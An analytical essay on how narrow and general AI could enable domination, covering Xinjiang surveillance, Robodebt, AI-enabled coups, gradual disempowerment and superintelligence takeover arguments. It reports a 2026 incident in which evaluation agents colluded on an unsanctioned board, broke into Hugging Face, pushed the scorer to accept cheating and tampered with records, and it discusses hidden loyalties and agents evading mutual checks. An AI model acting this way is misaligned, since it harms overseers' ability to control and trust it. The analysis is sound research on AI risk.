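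In Xinjiang, the Chinese authorities' Integrated Joint Operations Platform combined records from checkpoints, phones, vehicles and identity cards, and flagged people for officers to investigate. Its app prompted officers to record details as small as a person's height and blood type. Behaviour treated as suspicious included using too much electricity, avoiding the front door and not socialising with neighbours. According to a leaked official bulletin, published in 2019 by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the bulletin's term for the internment camps, and detained another 706 as criminal suspects.

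The software only gathered records and flagged names. People chose the criteria, knocked on the doors and guarded the camps, so the standard assessment is right that people did the subjugating. But residents had lost the ordinary means of resistance. No independent court could hear a detainee's case, and the authorities had recalled many residents' passports, so few could leave. The operators didn't prevent the detentions either, because enough of them were willing to act on the lists.

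### Robodebt

Even a much cruder system than these can put people at its operator's mercy. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The system had virtually no intelligence. According to Information Age, the department divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the figures didn't match, the system automatically raised a debt.

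The formula is wrong for anyone whose earnings vary. Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops working, claims a benefit for the other half and truthfully reports no income. Her yearly income is $13,000, which the formula averages to $500 a fortnight. She then appears to have hidden $500 a fortnight while she was on the benefit. An expert who examined the method for the official inquiry wrote in The Conversation that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

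By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal. It also looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so disproving a debt could require payslips from jobs people had left years before. In all, 526,000 people received notices. The government wrongly collected more than $750 million from 381,000 of them (The New Daily, 2023). The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving notices.

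Everyone had a formal right to appeal, and many people used it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that the lower tier of the appeals tribunal ruled against income averaging in numerous cases. The government never appealed a defeat to the tribunal's upper tier, and so avoided a more authoritative ruling on the method (University of Sydney, 2023). People who won their appeals escaped their debts, but the department kept sending the same notices to everyone else.

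The government tried the same approach in the Federal Court. A woman named Masterson brought a test case in February 2019, and in May, just before the hearing, the government cancelled her debt, which left the court with nothing to decide. Deanna Amato brought a second case, and the government cancelled her debt too. But it had already taken money from her and refused to pay interest on it, so the court still had a dispute to rule on. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone, and the court found Amato's debt unlawful. If the government had paid Amato the interest, it might have kept the scheme going longer.

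The victory took much more than one lawsuit. The Conversation, where social policy specialist Peter Whiteford and other academics responded to the inquiry's report, attributed the remedy to community activism, journalism, political scrutiny and legal aid together. These are roughly the ordinary means listed in the standard assessment, and they worked, but slowly. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, yet it lasted almost three more years. Compensation took even longer. The Federal Court approved a further $475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS News counted about 125,000 registered claimants, which makes the average about $3,800 each.

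Robodebt arguably shows the danger of officials who ignore the law, and the inquiry heard evidence that officials had ignored serious questions about the scheme's legality. Automation increased the harm by letting them accuse 20,000 people a week with little work, while the accused had the harder task of disproving the debts. Officials could have tried the same thing with paper and calculators, but staff who had to check each case by hand could hardly have accused so many people, and some of them would surely have noticed that the sums made no sense.

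The recipients could contest a debt, but for about four years they couldn't contest the practice of raising such debts. By Pettit's test, that looks like domination while it lasted, although, unlike in Xinjiang, a court could still end it.

### An algorithm that its operators can't overrule

Australia has since repeated part of this approach in aged care. Since November 2025 a rules-based algorithm, the Integrated Assessment Tool, has set how much funding older Australians receive for care at home, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. Human assessors enter the answers but can no longer override the result, as they could before that month. Senator David Pocock asked what the point of the assessors was. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that, according to evidence given to a Senate inquiry, officials decided to remove the override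 in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. That was within a year of the Robodebt inquiry's findings.

Officials may have had a respectable aim, since assessors differ and two people with the same needs should get the same money whoever visits them. Sparks and Jayaram see this consistency as part of automation's appeal. But a rule needs a way to handle unforeseen cases. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that assessors couldn't change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027.

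This case is milder than Robodebt. No one has shown that the tool was unlawful, and an independent official criticised it within a year. The case matters because people often propose a "human in the loop" as the safeguard against automated power. The assessors were in the loop and met the client in person, but they had no authority to use what they saw.

### Advertising and social media algorithms

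*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms already dominate people. This is much less obvious than domination by governments, which can imprison people or stop their pensions, because the companies only arrange what people see. Hamilton adopts Pettit's definition of domination, under which unused power is enough, so he doesn't have to show that the companies have manipulated anybody. He accepts recent research that dispels some of the fears about algorithms radicalising their users.

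Hamilton's most everyday example is a man shopping online for an engagement ring, who uses a private browsing window so that ring advertisements won't appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, yet he has changed his behaviour to suit a power he can't control, much as a slave humours a master. Hamilton also mentions a Facebook experiment in which people posted more positive or negative material depending on what the company put in their feeds. Platform owners have also made decisions at the level of whole countries without giving the people affected a say. Myanmar's military used Facebook to incite hatred and genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and the company had to decide whether to let it. Elon Musk, the owner of X, agreed to censor some posts before a Turkish election at the request of the country's leaders.

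The obvious objection is that influence isn't domination unless an agent controls it, and Sparks and Jayaram deny that algorithms have a will of their own. Hamilton thinks he can agree with them because, in his view, the executives hold the power and the algorithm is only their tool. He notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, turned down proposals that might have limited the spread of inflammatory posts because he feared they would hurt the business.

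That reply works for Facebook and X, where someone can identify the person who chose, but it works badly for another of Hamilton's examples, a teenager who changes how she treats her friends to rise in Snapchat's friendship rankings. Snapchat apparently meant the ranking to describe friendships, and nobody there set out to control her friendships. Hamilton follows Pettit in saying that unjust interference has to be a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices. Snapchat could change the ranking at any time, so it may well have power over her, but the pressure she feels isn't an exercise of that power.

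It is also unclear what counts as interference in Pettit's sense. Hiding a news story from someone might qualify. Showing her gloomier posts from her friends probably doesn't, however unpleasant it is. Keeping an engagement secret from an advertising network is also far from the basic liberties that Pettit wants to protect. The Rohingya case is different in kind because their lives were at stake, but the military carried out the persecution, and Facebook's power was its ability to hinder it.

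Users can also leave, and Hamilton has two replies. The first is that leaving is too hard, because avoiding Google's data collection altogether would mean giving up most of the internet, including for work. This is convincing for email and search but much less so for Snapchat. The second is that someone who deletes every account still lives under politicians and laws that other people chose partly under the influence of their feeds. This is true, but it applies equally to television and newspapers, as Hamilton concedes. If every influence on other voters dominates the people who live with the result, then everyone in a democracy is dominated by many sources, and "domination" no longer describes anything specific to algorithms.

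His argument is best read as a claim about particular companies with particular powers, and it then has some force. This reading also explains why modest controls can matter. Apple lets people refuse tracking across apps, and the European Union requires large platforms to do more to police their content. Both measures make the companies' power somewhat less arbitrary, even though the algorithms remain as capable as before.

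### Courts, exit and human operators

Robodebt ended when the government decided to stop it, and a camera network or a news feed would end the same way if its owners chose to stop. A narrow system doesn't hide, bargain or copy itself elsewhere to avoid being switched off. Safeguards against it only have to restrain its owners, which is an advantage over the more capable systems that people fear.

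Courts are the most important protection, provided they can rule on the method as well as on the individual case. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended changes that would help with this. The tribunal's successor would publish first-tier welfare decisions that involve significant points of law, so that later claimants could see earlier wins. Agencies would give people a clear path to review, explain automated decisions in plain language and open their algorithms to independent experts. The commission also suggested a body with power to audit such systems. These measures work only if the government obeys its judges. The same is true of a law that bans certain uses outright, as the EU's does.

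Being able to leave protects people from companies better than from states. Someone can leave a social network, though they lose something by leaving, but a person who needs a welfare payment has only one place to get it. Leaving doesn't protect people from companies either when every employer or bank uses the same software, or when leaving one service means losing access to most others.

The last limit is that narrow AI depends on many people to carry out its users' aims. Someone has to act on a match, make the arrest and guard the prisoner, and any of these people might refuse, leak information or do the job badly. This protection can fail when people simply obey, as the Xinjiang police did, or when a rule change removes their discretion, as happened to the aged-care assessors. It can also weaken as the technology spreads. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired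 significantly fewer officers in the year after they bought face-recognition AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

But those departments still hired people. A ruler with only narrow AI can watch far more citizens per officer, but he still needs officers and the taxpayers who fund them. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that elites and workers have depended on one another throughout history, and that sufficiently capable AI and humanoid robots would end that dependence.

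## How general AI could remove the need for human cooperation

A medieval lord was far richer than anyone else on his estate, but he couldn't grow his own food or keep his own accounts. Carvalho lists a steward, a clerk, a butcher and a blacksmith among the people a lord needed. Later rulers have also needed soldiers, tax officials and engineers, and people who do necessary work can refuse to do it.

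In 1973 the US president, Richard Nixon, ordered the dismissal of a prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned rather than obey, and his deputy refused too. The next official in line carried out the order, but the outcry helped to force Nixon from office within a year. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, cites this episode as one of several refusals. Others involve company whistleblowers and soldiers who wouldn't help with a coup.

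People's ability to refuse orders has much of its effect before anyone refuses, because a ruler who expects refusals never gives the order, or offers people something for their cooperation. Carvalho argues that European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up wealth and power to democratic states because strikes and riots threatened their factories and their own safety. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that a government can't do too much harm to the part of the population that its soldiers and police come from, since those soldiers and police might overthrow it or stand by while others do.

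The need for human cooperation has never been a reliable check on power. According to Forethought, more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and each needed people willing to go along with it. The check gives much less protection to minorities with little influence in the army or police. In Xinjiang, enough officers obeyed orders for the state to detain Uyghurs en masse.

General AI threatens the check that the need for human cooperation places on power in a way that narrow AI does not. When a machine takes over one task, people can usually move to another, but a general system could do that one too. Carvalho points out that earlier machines mostly took over physical work, which left people free to move into work that needed thought. He doubts that there are many kinds of work beyond that for people to move into.

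General AI would remove the need for human cooperation only if it could do the work, someone put it in the job, and it followed orders. As of December 2026, AI can do a good deal of desk work but much less of what soldiers and police do. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run in early 2025 and could cost less than $1 once factories make them in large numbers. But robots that match people at every physical task would still need significant technical progress.

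### A small group seizes power

People who plan a coup normally have to win over part of the armed forces and persuade the rest not to intervene. Forethought describes three ways advanced AI could make this easier. A leader could replace staff with systems loyal only to him. Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that other institutions then buy, or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to out-plan everyone else. Forethought assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as strategy and weapons design, though far less capable AI could replace an ordinary clerk or sentry.

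A simple example shows what happens to the power of refusal. Suppose a general needs 40% of a country's security force to take and hold the capital, while the others stay in their barracks. If the whole force is human, the coup fails when more than 60% refuse. Now suppose that machines which always obey the general replace a share *a* of the force, and that each is worth one soldier. If a share *r* of the remaining soldiers refuse, the general commands this share of the force:

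a + (1 − a)(1 − r)

The coup fails if the total is below 0.4, which requires r to be greater than 0.6 / (1 − a). The table shows the results for this coup and for one that needs only 10% of the force.

| Share of the force automated | Human refusals needed to stop a coup that takes 40% of the force | Human refusals needed to stop a coup that takes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | More than 60% | More than 90% |
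| 5% | More than 63% | More than 95% |
| 10% | More than 67% | No number is enough |
| 20% | More than 75% | No number is enough |
| 30% | More than 86% | No number is enough |
| 40% | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Soldiers can no longer stop a coup by refusing to take part once the automated share of the army equals the share the coup needs, which can happen long before the army is fully automated. The 10% column may be more realistic, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

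The example leaves out that soldiers don't decide in isolation and that machines need maintenance. Plotters often win by making success look inevitable. A soldier who sees obedient machines in the streets has less reason to think that refusing will help, so the check would probably weaken sooner than the table suggests. The need for maintenance could preserve some of the check, because technicians can also refuse. If every ten machines need one technician, then 4,000 machines in a force of 10,000 need 400 willing people. But a general can hand-pick 400 loyal technicians far more easily than 4,000 loyal soldiers.

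The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the machines obey the general. If they obey the law instead, automation makes a coup harder. If 40% of the force is automated and every machine refuses to take part, the general can draw only on the human 60%, and the coup fails if more than a third of those soldiers refuse. Copies of the same system tend to behave alike, so the few people who design it make a decision that thousands of soldiers once made separately.

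Forethought therefore recommends that AI systems follow the law and that no single person direct enough of them to stage a coup. It also recommends that armies buy from several suppliers whose systems come from different AI developers. Suppose machines make up 60% of the force and three suppliers each provide a third of them. A general who has corrupted one supplier's machines controls 20% of the force, and if the other machines stay idle, he also needs half of the human soldiers. If all the machines came from that supplier, he would need no human soldiers. Using several suppliers works only if they are independent. If they all use one company's AI to design their machines, a single hidden loyalty could spread to every model.

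It is also unclear whose reading of the law a machine should follow. If it always defers to the supreme court, the judges could use it to take power. Forethought observes that an army today would probably ignore a court that baselessly claimed to be the government. If the machine interprets the law itself, someone may find a loophole its designers missed. Generals may also not want a weapon that can refuse orders, especially when they expect a war. The military systems in use when Forethought published its report simply followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for keeping them legal.

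Despite these serious difficulties, command rules look like one of the better protections, provided governments adopt them while armies still depend on soldiers. Nearly everyone powerful has a reason to support them, since few can be confident of ending up in charge. Even a successful plotter's allies would be at risk, because he could later replace them with machines too.

Carvalho is more concerned with how an existing elite could entrench itself without a coup. He describes a scenario, which he calls a tail risk, in which governments that fear falling behind their rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary regulation. This advantage helps the companies buy up energy, logistics and other industries, until they can punish a firm or even a country by cutting off the AI it relies on, which would act much like a national strike. Falling wages also reduce income tax revenue, so the government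 has to bargain with the same companies for money.

In his most extreme scenario, the rich stop needing customers too. A family that owns a car factory converts it to make robots, which then build the family's houses, grow its food and clean its rooms. The family sells nothing and pays no wages, so there are few transactions to tax. It would have no material interest in whether anyone else was healthy or educated.

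One economic objection is that if the rich withdrew from the market, everyone else could go on working for and trading with one another. They would be poorer than the rich but not necessarily worse off than before. For the outcome to be as bad as Carvalho fears, the rich would also have to take the land, energy and raw materials that other people need, or use force against them.

After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its inexpensive R1 model in January 2025, Carvalho considered a different objection, that anyone might be able to run an AGI at low cost. No company could then threaten to cut people off, and every country could have its own systems. He thinks this would reduce the concentration of wealth, but he expects some of it to remain, because demanding uses may still need huge amounts of computing power and governments may restrict access on security grounds. Competition among AI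 companies also would not make employers need workers again. It would help people mainly by letting them own capable systems.

His remedies are mostly political. Competition law, which now focuses on consumers' welfare, would aim to limit the accumulation of economic control. Countries outside the United States would develop their own AI, and some legislators would be ordinary citizens chosen by lot.

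### Society gradually stops needing people

People could lose their leverage without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work, so they have to keep people reasonably well and willing to do it. AI could remove the need for human work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect deliberate steering to weaken as a result.

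In the economy, the process begins when firms replace staff with AI because their competitors are doing so. In the United States, pay for labour has been about 60% of national income for more than a century, and household spending is about 70%. Most people can buy coffee because somebody pays them to work, and farmers and baristas supply it because they are paid too. If AI did most of the work, the money would go to whoever owned the AI, or possibly to the AI systems themselves, and firms would have less reason to make things for everyone else.

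Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first, as automation makes the remaining human workers more productive, and then collapse before the last tasks are automated. If the model is right, high wages are weak evidence that workers are safe.

General AI could end the state's dependence on its citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state with "rentier states", which live off oil or similar income and tend to be less answerable to their people. They contrast these with South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments needed educated workers, and investment in schooling and the rule of law helped to bring about democracy within two generations. AI could also replace the police and soldiers who might refuse orders, and it could make law so complicated that nobody could follow it without help.

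Their argument about culture is more speculative. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which limits how harmful it can become. But if AI systems write the material, pass it on and make up much of the audience, an idea could spread without doing people any good. Their best example is mild. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and people found they could easily bring out the same personality in models from other companies.

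Kulveit and colleagues object that replacing lost wages with a government income, funded by taxes on AI companies, would make people dependent on the state. Citizens have some influence over a government that needs their taxes, but a government that pays their income has power over them. People who live on payments that an unchecked ruler could stop are dominated, by Pettit's test, even if the money always arrives.

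Democratic ownership would be an improvement. If every citizen held shares in the AI companies, or in a public fund that owned them, their income would be a property right, which is harder to take away than a benefit. They could also vote on how the companies behaved. But they would still depend on courts and police to enforce their property rights. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the English landowners, who began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This example is less worrying than it sounds, because the landowners lost influence but were hardly subjugated.

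Old-age pensions are some evidence that people can keep political influence when their labor is little needed. Retired people do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend a great deal on their pensions, largely because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one. Institutions can evidently outlast some of the conditions that produced them. However, Norway still staffs its ministries and army with Norwegians, and pension systems still need workers to collect the money and pay it out. No country has ever been able to do without its people entirely, so there is no historical evidence on whether voting rights would survive if one could.

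Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Real people interpret what is happening to them and organise. They may act on what they expect AI to do, as depositors who expect a bank to fail can bring it down, so the greatest upheaval might come before the technology arrives. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, likewise says that mass unemployment could lead to political instability.

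The possibility of resistance is a good argument against treating gradual disempowerment as inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect it to be costly, because a country that limits AI gives up some of the economic gains and may fall behind one that doesn't. Conflict also doesn't guarantee a good result. Chinese police responded to unrest by buying more face recognition, and a frightened government might automate its security forces sooner. People can resist most effectively while the economy still needs their labour, but wages may be rising then, and few may see a reason to strike.

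Courts and ministries could take decades to hand over their work to AI, and many constitutions assume human judges and legislators. That would give people time to notice and object. But companies can change much faster than laws, and institutions can also be slow to correct mistakes. Even Robodebt lasted about four years. There is good reason to expect AI to weaken people's bargaining power, but it is much less certain where the process would end.

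### AI systems take power themselves

When AI does the work that soldiers and officials used to do, the ability to refuse orders may pass to the AI rather than disappear. A government that couldn't function for a day without its AI systems would depend on them as earlier governments depended on their armies, some of which seized power.

AI systems could remove the need for human cooperation through sheer numbers, even if no single system were a genius. Forethought estimates that by 2030 one AI company might control the equivalent of between 5 million and 50 billion human workers. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much computing power it takes to match a human brain. Even at the low end, 5 million skilled workers who never slept would be a very large organisation.

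The positions AI agents held would matter as much as their numbers. A ministry might have AI agents draft its orders, then make its payments, and then check the work of other agents. Each step might save money and seem to go well. After some years, the experienced staff would have retired, and the minister would learn what the agents were doing only from reports written by other agents. If the agents shared an aim that conflicted with the minister's, they could do a great deal before anyone noticed, and nobody left could run the ministry without them. This example assumes such an aim and is not evidence that agents would form one.

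A person who used AI to seize power could then lose it to the AI. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that the plotter would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check. A misaligned system would then be very well placed to take over.

The usual proposed safeguard is to have rival AI systems watch one another. A ministry could use agents from several developers, so that a takeover would require cooperation between systems with different training and perhaps different aims. This fails if the agents cooperate without permission, and by 2026 there was evidence that they sometimes do. The ministry could also keep enough human staff to run essential services, although it would be paying people for work that machines do more cheaply.

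In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another during a cybersecurity evaluation, communicated on an unsanctioned message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in the same report that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. The agents also spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept cheating, and they tried to tamper with records.

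The incident shows that agents that aren't superintelligent can divide up work and pursue a shared aim for days, even when their developer meant to keep them apart. It also weakens the case for relying on many agents to check one another, at least when they come from the same developer and face the same task. Agents from different developers might have behaved differently, but the incident didn't test that.

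The Hugging Face incident isn't evidence that the agents wanted to rule anyone. Their goal was much narrower, and breaking into a company's computers didn't subjugate its staff. An agent that breaks rules to get a better score is misaligned, and people should worry about giving it control of anything important. It is a separate question whether the agent would also try to keep that control against people's wishes. METR wants fuller inquiries to cover related questions, such as whether agents would have gone further in other circumstances and whether particular training caused the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

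Such inquiries could take weeks or months, but the three people who investigated this incident had six days at OpenAI's offices. One of them, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a personal opinion, and the incident alone cannot establish that it might be the last warning.

By METR's figures, around 500 of the agents on the board stayed out of the attack, though some may have had no opportunity to join. Readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on LessWrong pointed out one that had looked at what another agent was doing, judged it malicious and declined to join. The attack still went ahead, as a coup can when too few soldiers refuse to take part.

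## Why a superintelligence would be hard to resist

A coup can fail because too few soldiers agree to take part. Some people fear that a hostile superintelligence would win even if every soldier on Earth fought against it. Their argument takes the hostility for granted, since whether a superintelligence would want a conflict is a separate question. It has four premises:

1. A superintelligence would plan, persuade, do research and coordinate better than people do.
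2. It could turn those abilities into material power, such as money, machines and weapons.
3. It would do this faster than people could respond.
4. People who lost would never get another chance.

If each premise had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 24% (0.7⁴). But *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) notes that several researchers think such arguments describe many separate paths to catastrophe, and that people misread them as a single chain. An AI that couldn't persuade anybody might still win by inventing weapons. The danger can therefore remain even if the first premise is partly false. However, a slow or reversible takeover would be much less frightening by any path.

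### Whether it would outthink humanity

Bostrom names six "superpowers", abilities that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter of his book that covers them, summarises what each would be for.

| Ability | Use in a conflict |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
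| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating military force and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the takeover |

An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the world. This is much stricter than the definition of superintelligence, which compares a system with the best individual humans. A machine could be a far better strategist than any general and still lose to all the world's armed forces working together and using their own computers. But Bostrom argues that one strong ability can produce the others. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacked.

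The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives several reasons why AI would not stop at the human level. One is that the birth canal limited how large evolution could make the human brain, whereas a company can often give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Another is that the program AlphaGo Zero took three days to go from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing it better than any human. A third is that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire.

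The examples are not equally convincing. A program can learn Go by playing itself millions of times because the game has fixed rules and a clear winner, but it has no comparable way to practise conquering the world. A machine's switching speed is also a poor guide to how long it takes to form a good plan. Still, the basic point that machines could become more intelligent than people seems right, because nothing about the human brain suggests that it is the best possible one.

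*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the most detailed case against this premise. They accept that machines far outperform people at chess, where speed of calculation matters, but think that few real-world tasks are like chess. They argue that in many tasks the outcome depends so much on chance that trained people already do about as well as possible. They made two testable predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

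AI has caught up quickly at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The comparison relied on human forecasts from 2024. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

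*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still individually outscored every bot.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, because bots have matched trained people but not outperformed them. If trained people are close to the limit of what anyone can predict, the bots' scores should level off near where they are now, so the prediction is wrong if the scores keep rising. A strategist also needs to forecast what would happen if it took some action, which is harder. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander lists these conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for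 AI.

The evidence on persuasion is worse for their view. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI competed against professional canvassers and world championship debaters, among others. The AI was reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and stood to win £1,000. It was also more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. Coached experts could match the AI only when it had to write at human speed and length, which suggests that it won mainly by supplying more information faster.

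So speed matters in at least one area that Narayanan and Kapoor expected to be unlike chess. But their prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and people give to charity willingly. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), which tested older models, found that AI's advantage depended on the circumstances and shrank with repeated interactions. In an open war, people would also have good reason to distrust anything the enemy told them. Persuasion would be much more useful to an AI before the conflict, or if it could pose as a human.

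Some limits on prediction remain however intelligent the forecaster is. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measuring today's conditions twice as accurately extends the useful forecast by only two days, and measuring them a million times more accurately extends it by about 40, because a million is about 20 doublings. If politics is similarly chaotic, a superintelligence could not plan every step of a takeover years ahead. But generals can win wars without forecasting every event, by keeping their options open and responding to surprises, and a machine that thought faster than its opponents would presumably be better at both.

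AI's clearest advantage may be coordination. *Superintelligence 5*, another of the reading group's guides, explains that a group of minds becomes more capable when it gains members or organises them better. A developer can copy an AI in minutes, and the copies start with the same knowledge and goals. Human conspirators have to trust one another. If each of 100 conspirators has an independent 1% chance of revealing the plot, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. If one copy of an AI keeps the secret, the other 99 might keep it for the same reason.

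By the same logic, every copy shares the same weaknesses, and people could find them by studying a captured copy. Real AI agents also don't coordinate perfectly; hundreds of the agents on the message board stayed out of the attack on Hugging Face. Using more agents doesn't guarantee better results, either. In Wilson's contest, a team of all 274 bots did much worse against the professionals than the ten best bots, scoring about 12 points below them per question.

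Bostrom's account depends heavily on unity. He thinks a patient actor with no opponents or internal divisions could eventually take over much of the accessible universe with no more than human intelligence. If he is right, people haven't done so partly because they oppose one another.

### Whether intelligence brings power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, matters more than intelligence. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them change the planet's climate. People can use AI as one more tool, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. They would therefore focus on keeping capable systems from gaining power, for example by giving each one only the access it needs and installing circuit breakers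 that stop it automatically.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that ability and power are different. A superintelligence on a sealed computer that nobody consulted could do nothing to anyone. But an AI may be able to gain access that nobody gave it, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. And people working with AI can match a hostile AI only if their own systems are loyal and nearly as capable. In chess, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

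Their essay explicitly excludes military AI, which is a large omission when the question is who would win a war. Another critic, oliviahelens, objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that they move too quickly from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is like earlier technologies. Gradual effects also don't rule out subjugation, since an occupation can happen gradually.

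The usual argument that intelligence brings power compares humans with other apes. Bostrom observes in *Superintelligence* that although gorillas are stronger than humans, their fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. If machines surpassed people in general intelligence, the fate of humanity would depend on the machines in the same way.

*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who replies that a much larger increase in brain size came before humans appeared and brought no comparable gain in power. He asks whether a superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. Members of the reading group added that people 20,000 years ago had roughly modern brains but very little of modern humanity's power. The difference came from language, writing and knowledge that accumulated over generations. Another member answered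 that even Stone Age humans had spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did.

Intelligence seems to have been necessary for human dominance but slow to produce it. An AI would not have to repeat those 20,000 years, because language models learn from an enormous store of human writing and so begin with much of the knowledge that took people so long to collect. They would still lack farms, factories and armies. People also have defences that gorillas never had, since they can inspect the machine while they are building it, and it will depend on them for electricity for some time.

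The Spanish conquests of the sixteenth century are the other common comparison. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. But the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Aztecs. They had steel weapons, horses and guns. Tens of thousands of local allies who hated Aztec rule did much of the fighting. In 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the capital and killed hundreds of them. Smallpox then killed many people in the city, including the new emperor. Francisco Pizarro had fewer than 200 men when he captured the Inca emperor in 1532, but disease and a civil war had already weakened the empire.

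These conquests are therefore poor evidence that the cleverer side wins. They show that a tiny force can defeat an empire by exploiting its divisions and attacking the few people it depends on. A hostile AI might similarly find allies among governments that wanted help against their rivals or people who wanted money. But it would have to make or steal its own equivalents of the conquerors' steel and smallpox.

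People who compare a superintelligence to past conquerors tend to pick conquests that succeeded. The United States had far better weapons than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars. However, it had limited aims and could withdraw, which may not be true of a machine fighting for its own survival.

An attacker without an army can use software to damage machinery. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, destroyed centrifuges in an Iranian uranium plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings. But skilled people had to build it, and it only delayed Iran's nuclear programme.

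Money is a more fragile source of power because it works only while people honour it. One member of the reading group imagined an AI trading so well that it came to own much of the world's wealth. Another replied that governments would sooner close the stock markets and make people buy shares in person than allow that. This reply is convincing if everyone knows who owns the money, but an AI that spread it among thousands of companies and human agents would be much harder to dispossess.

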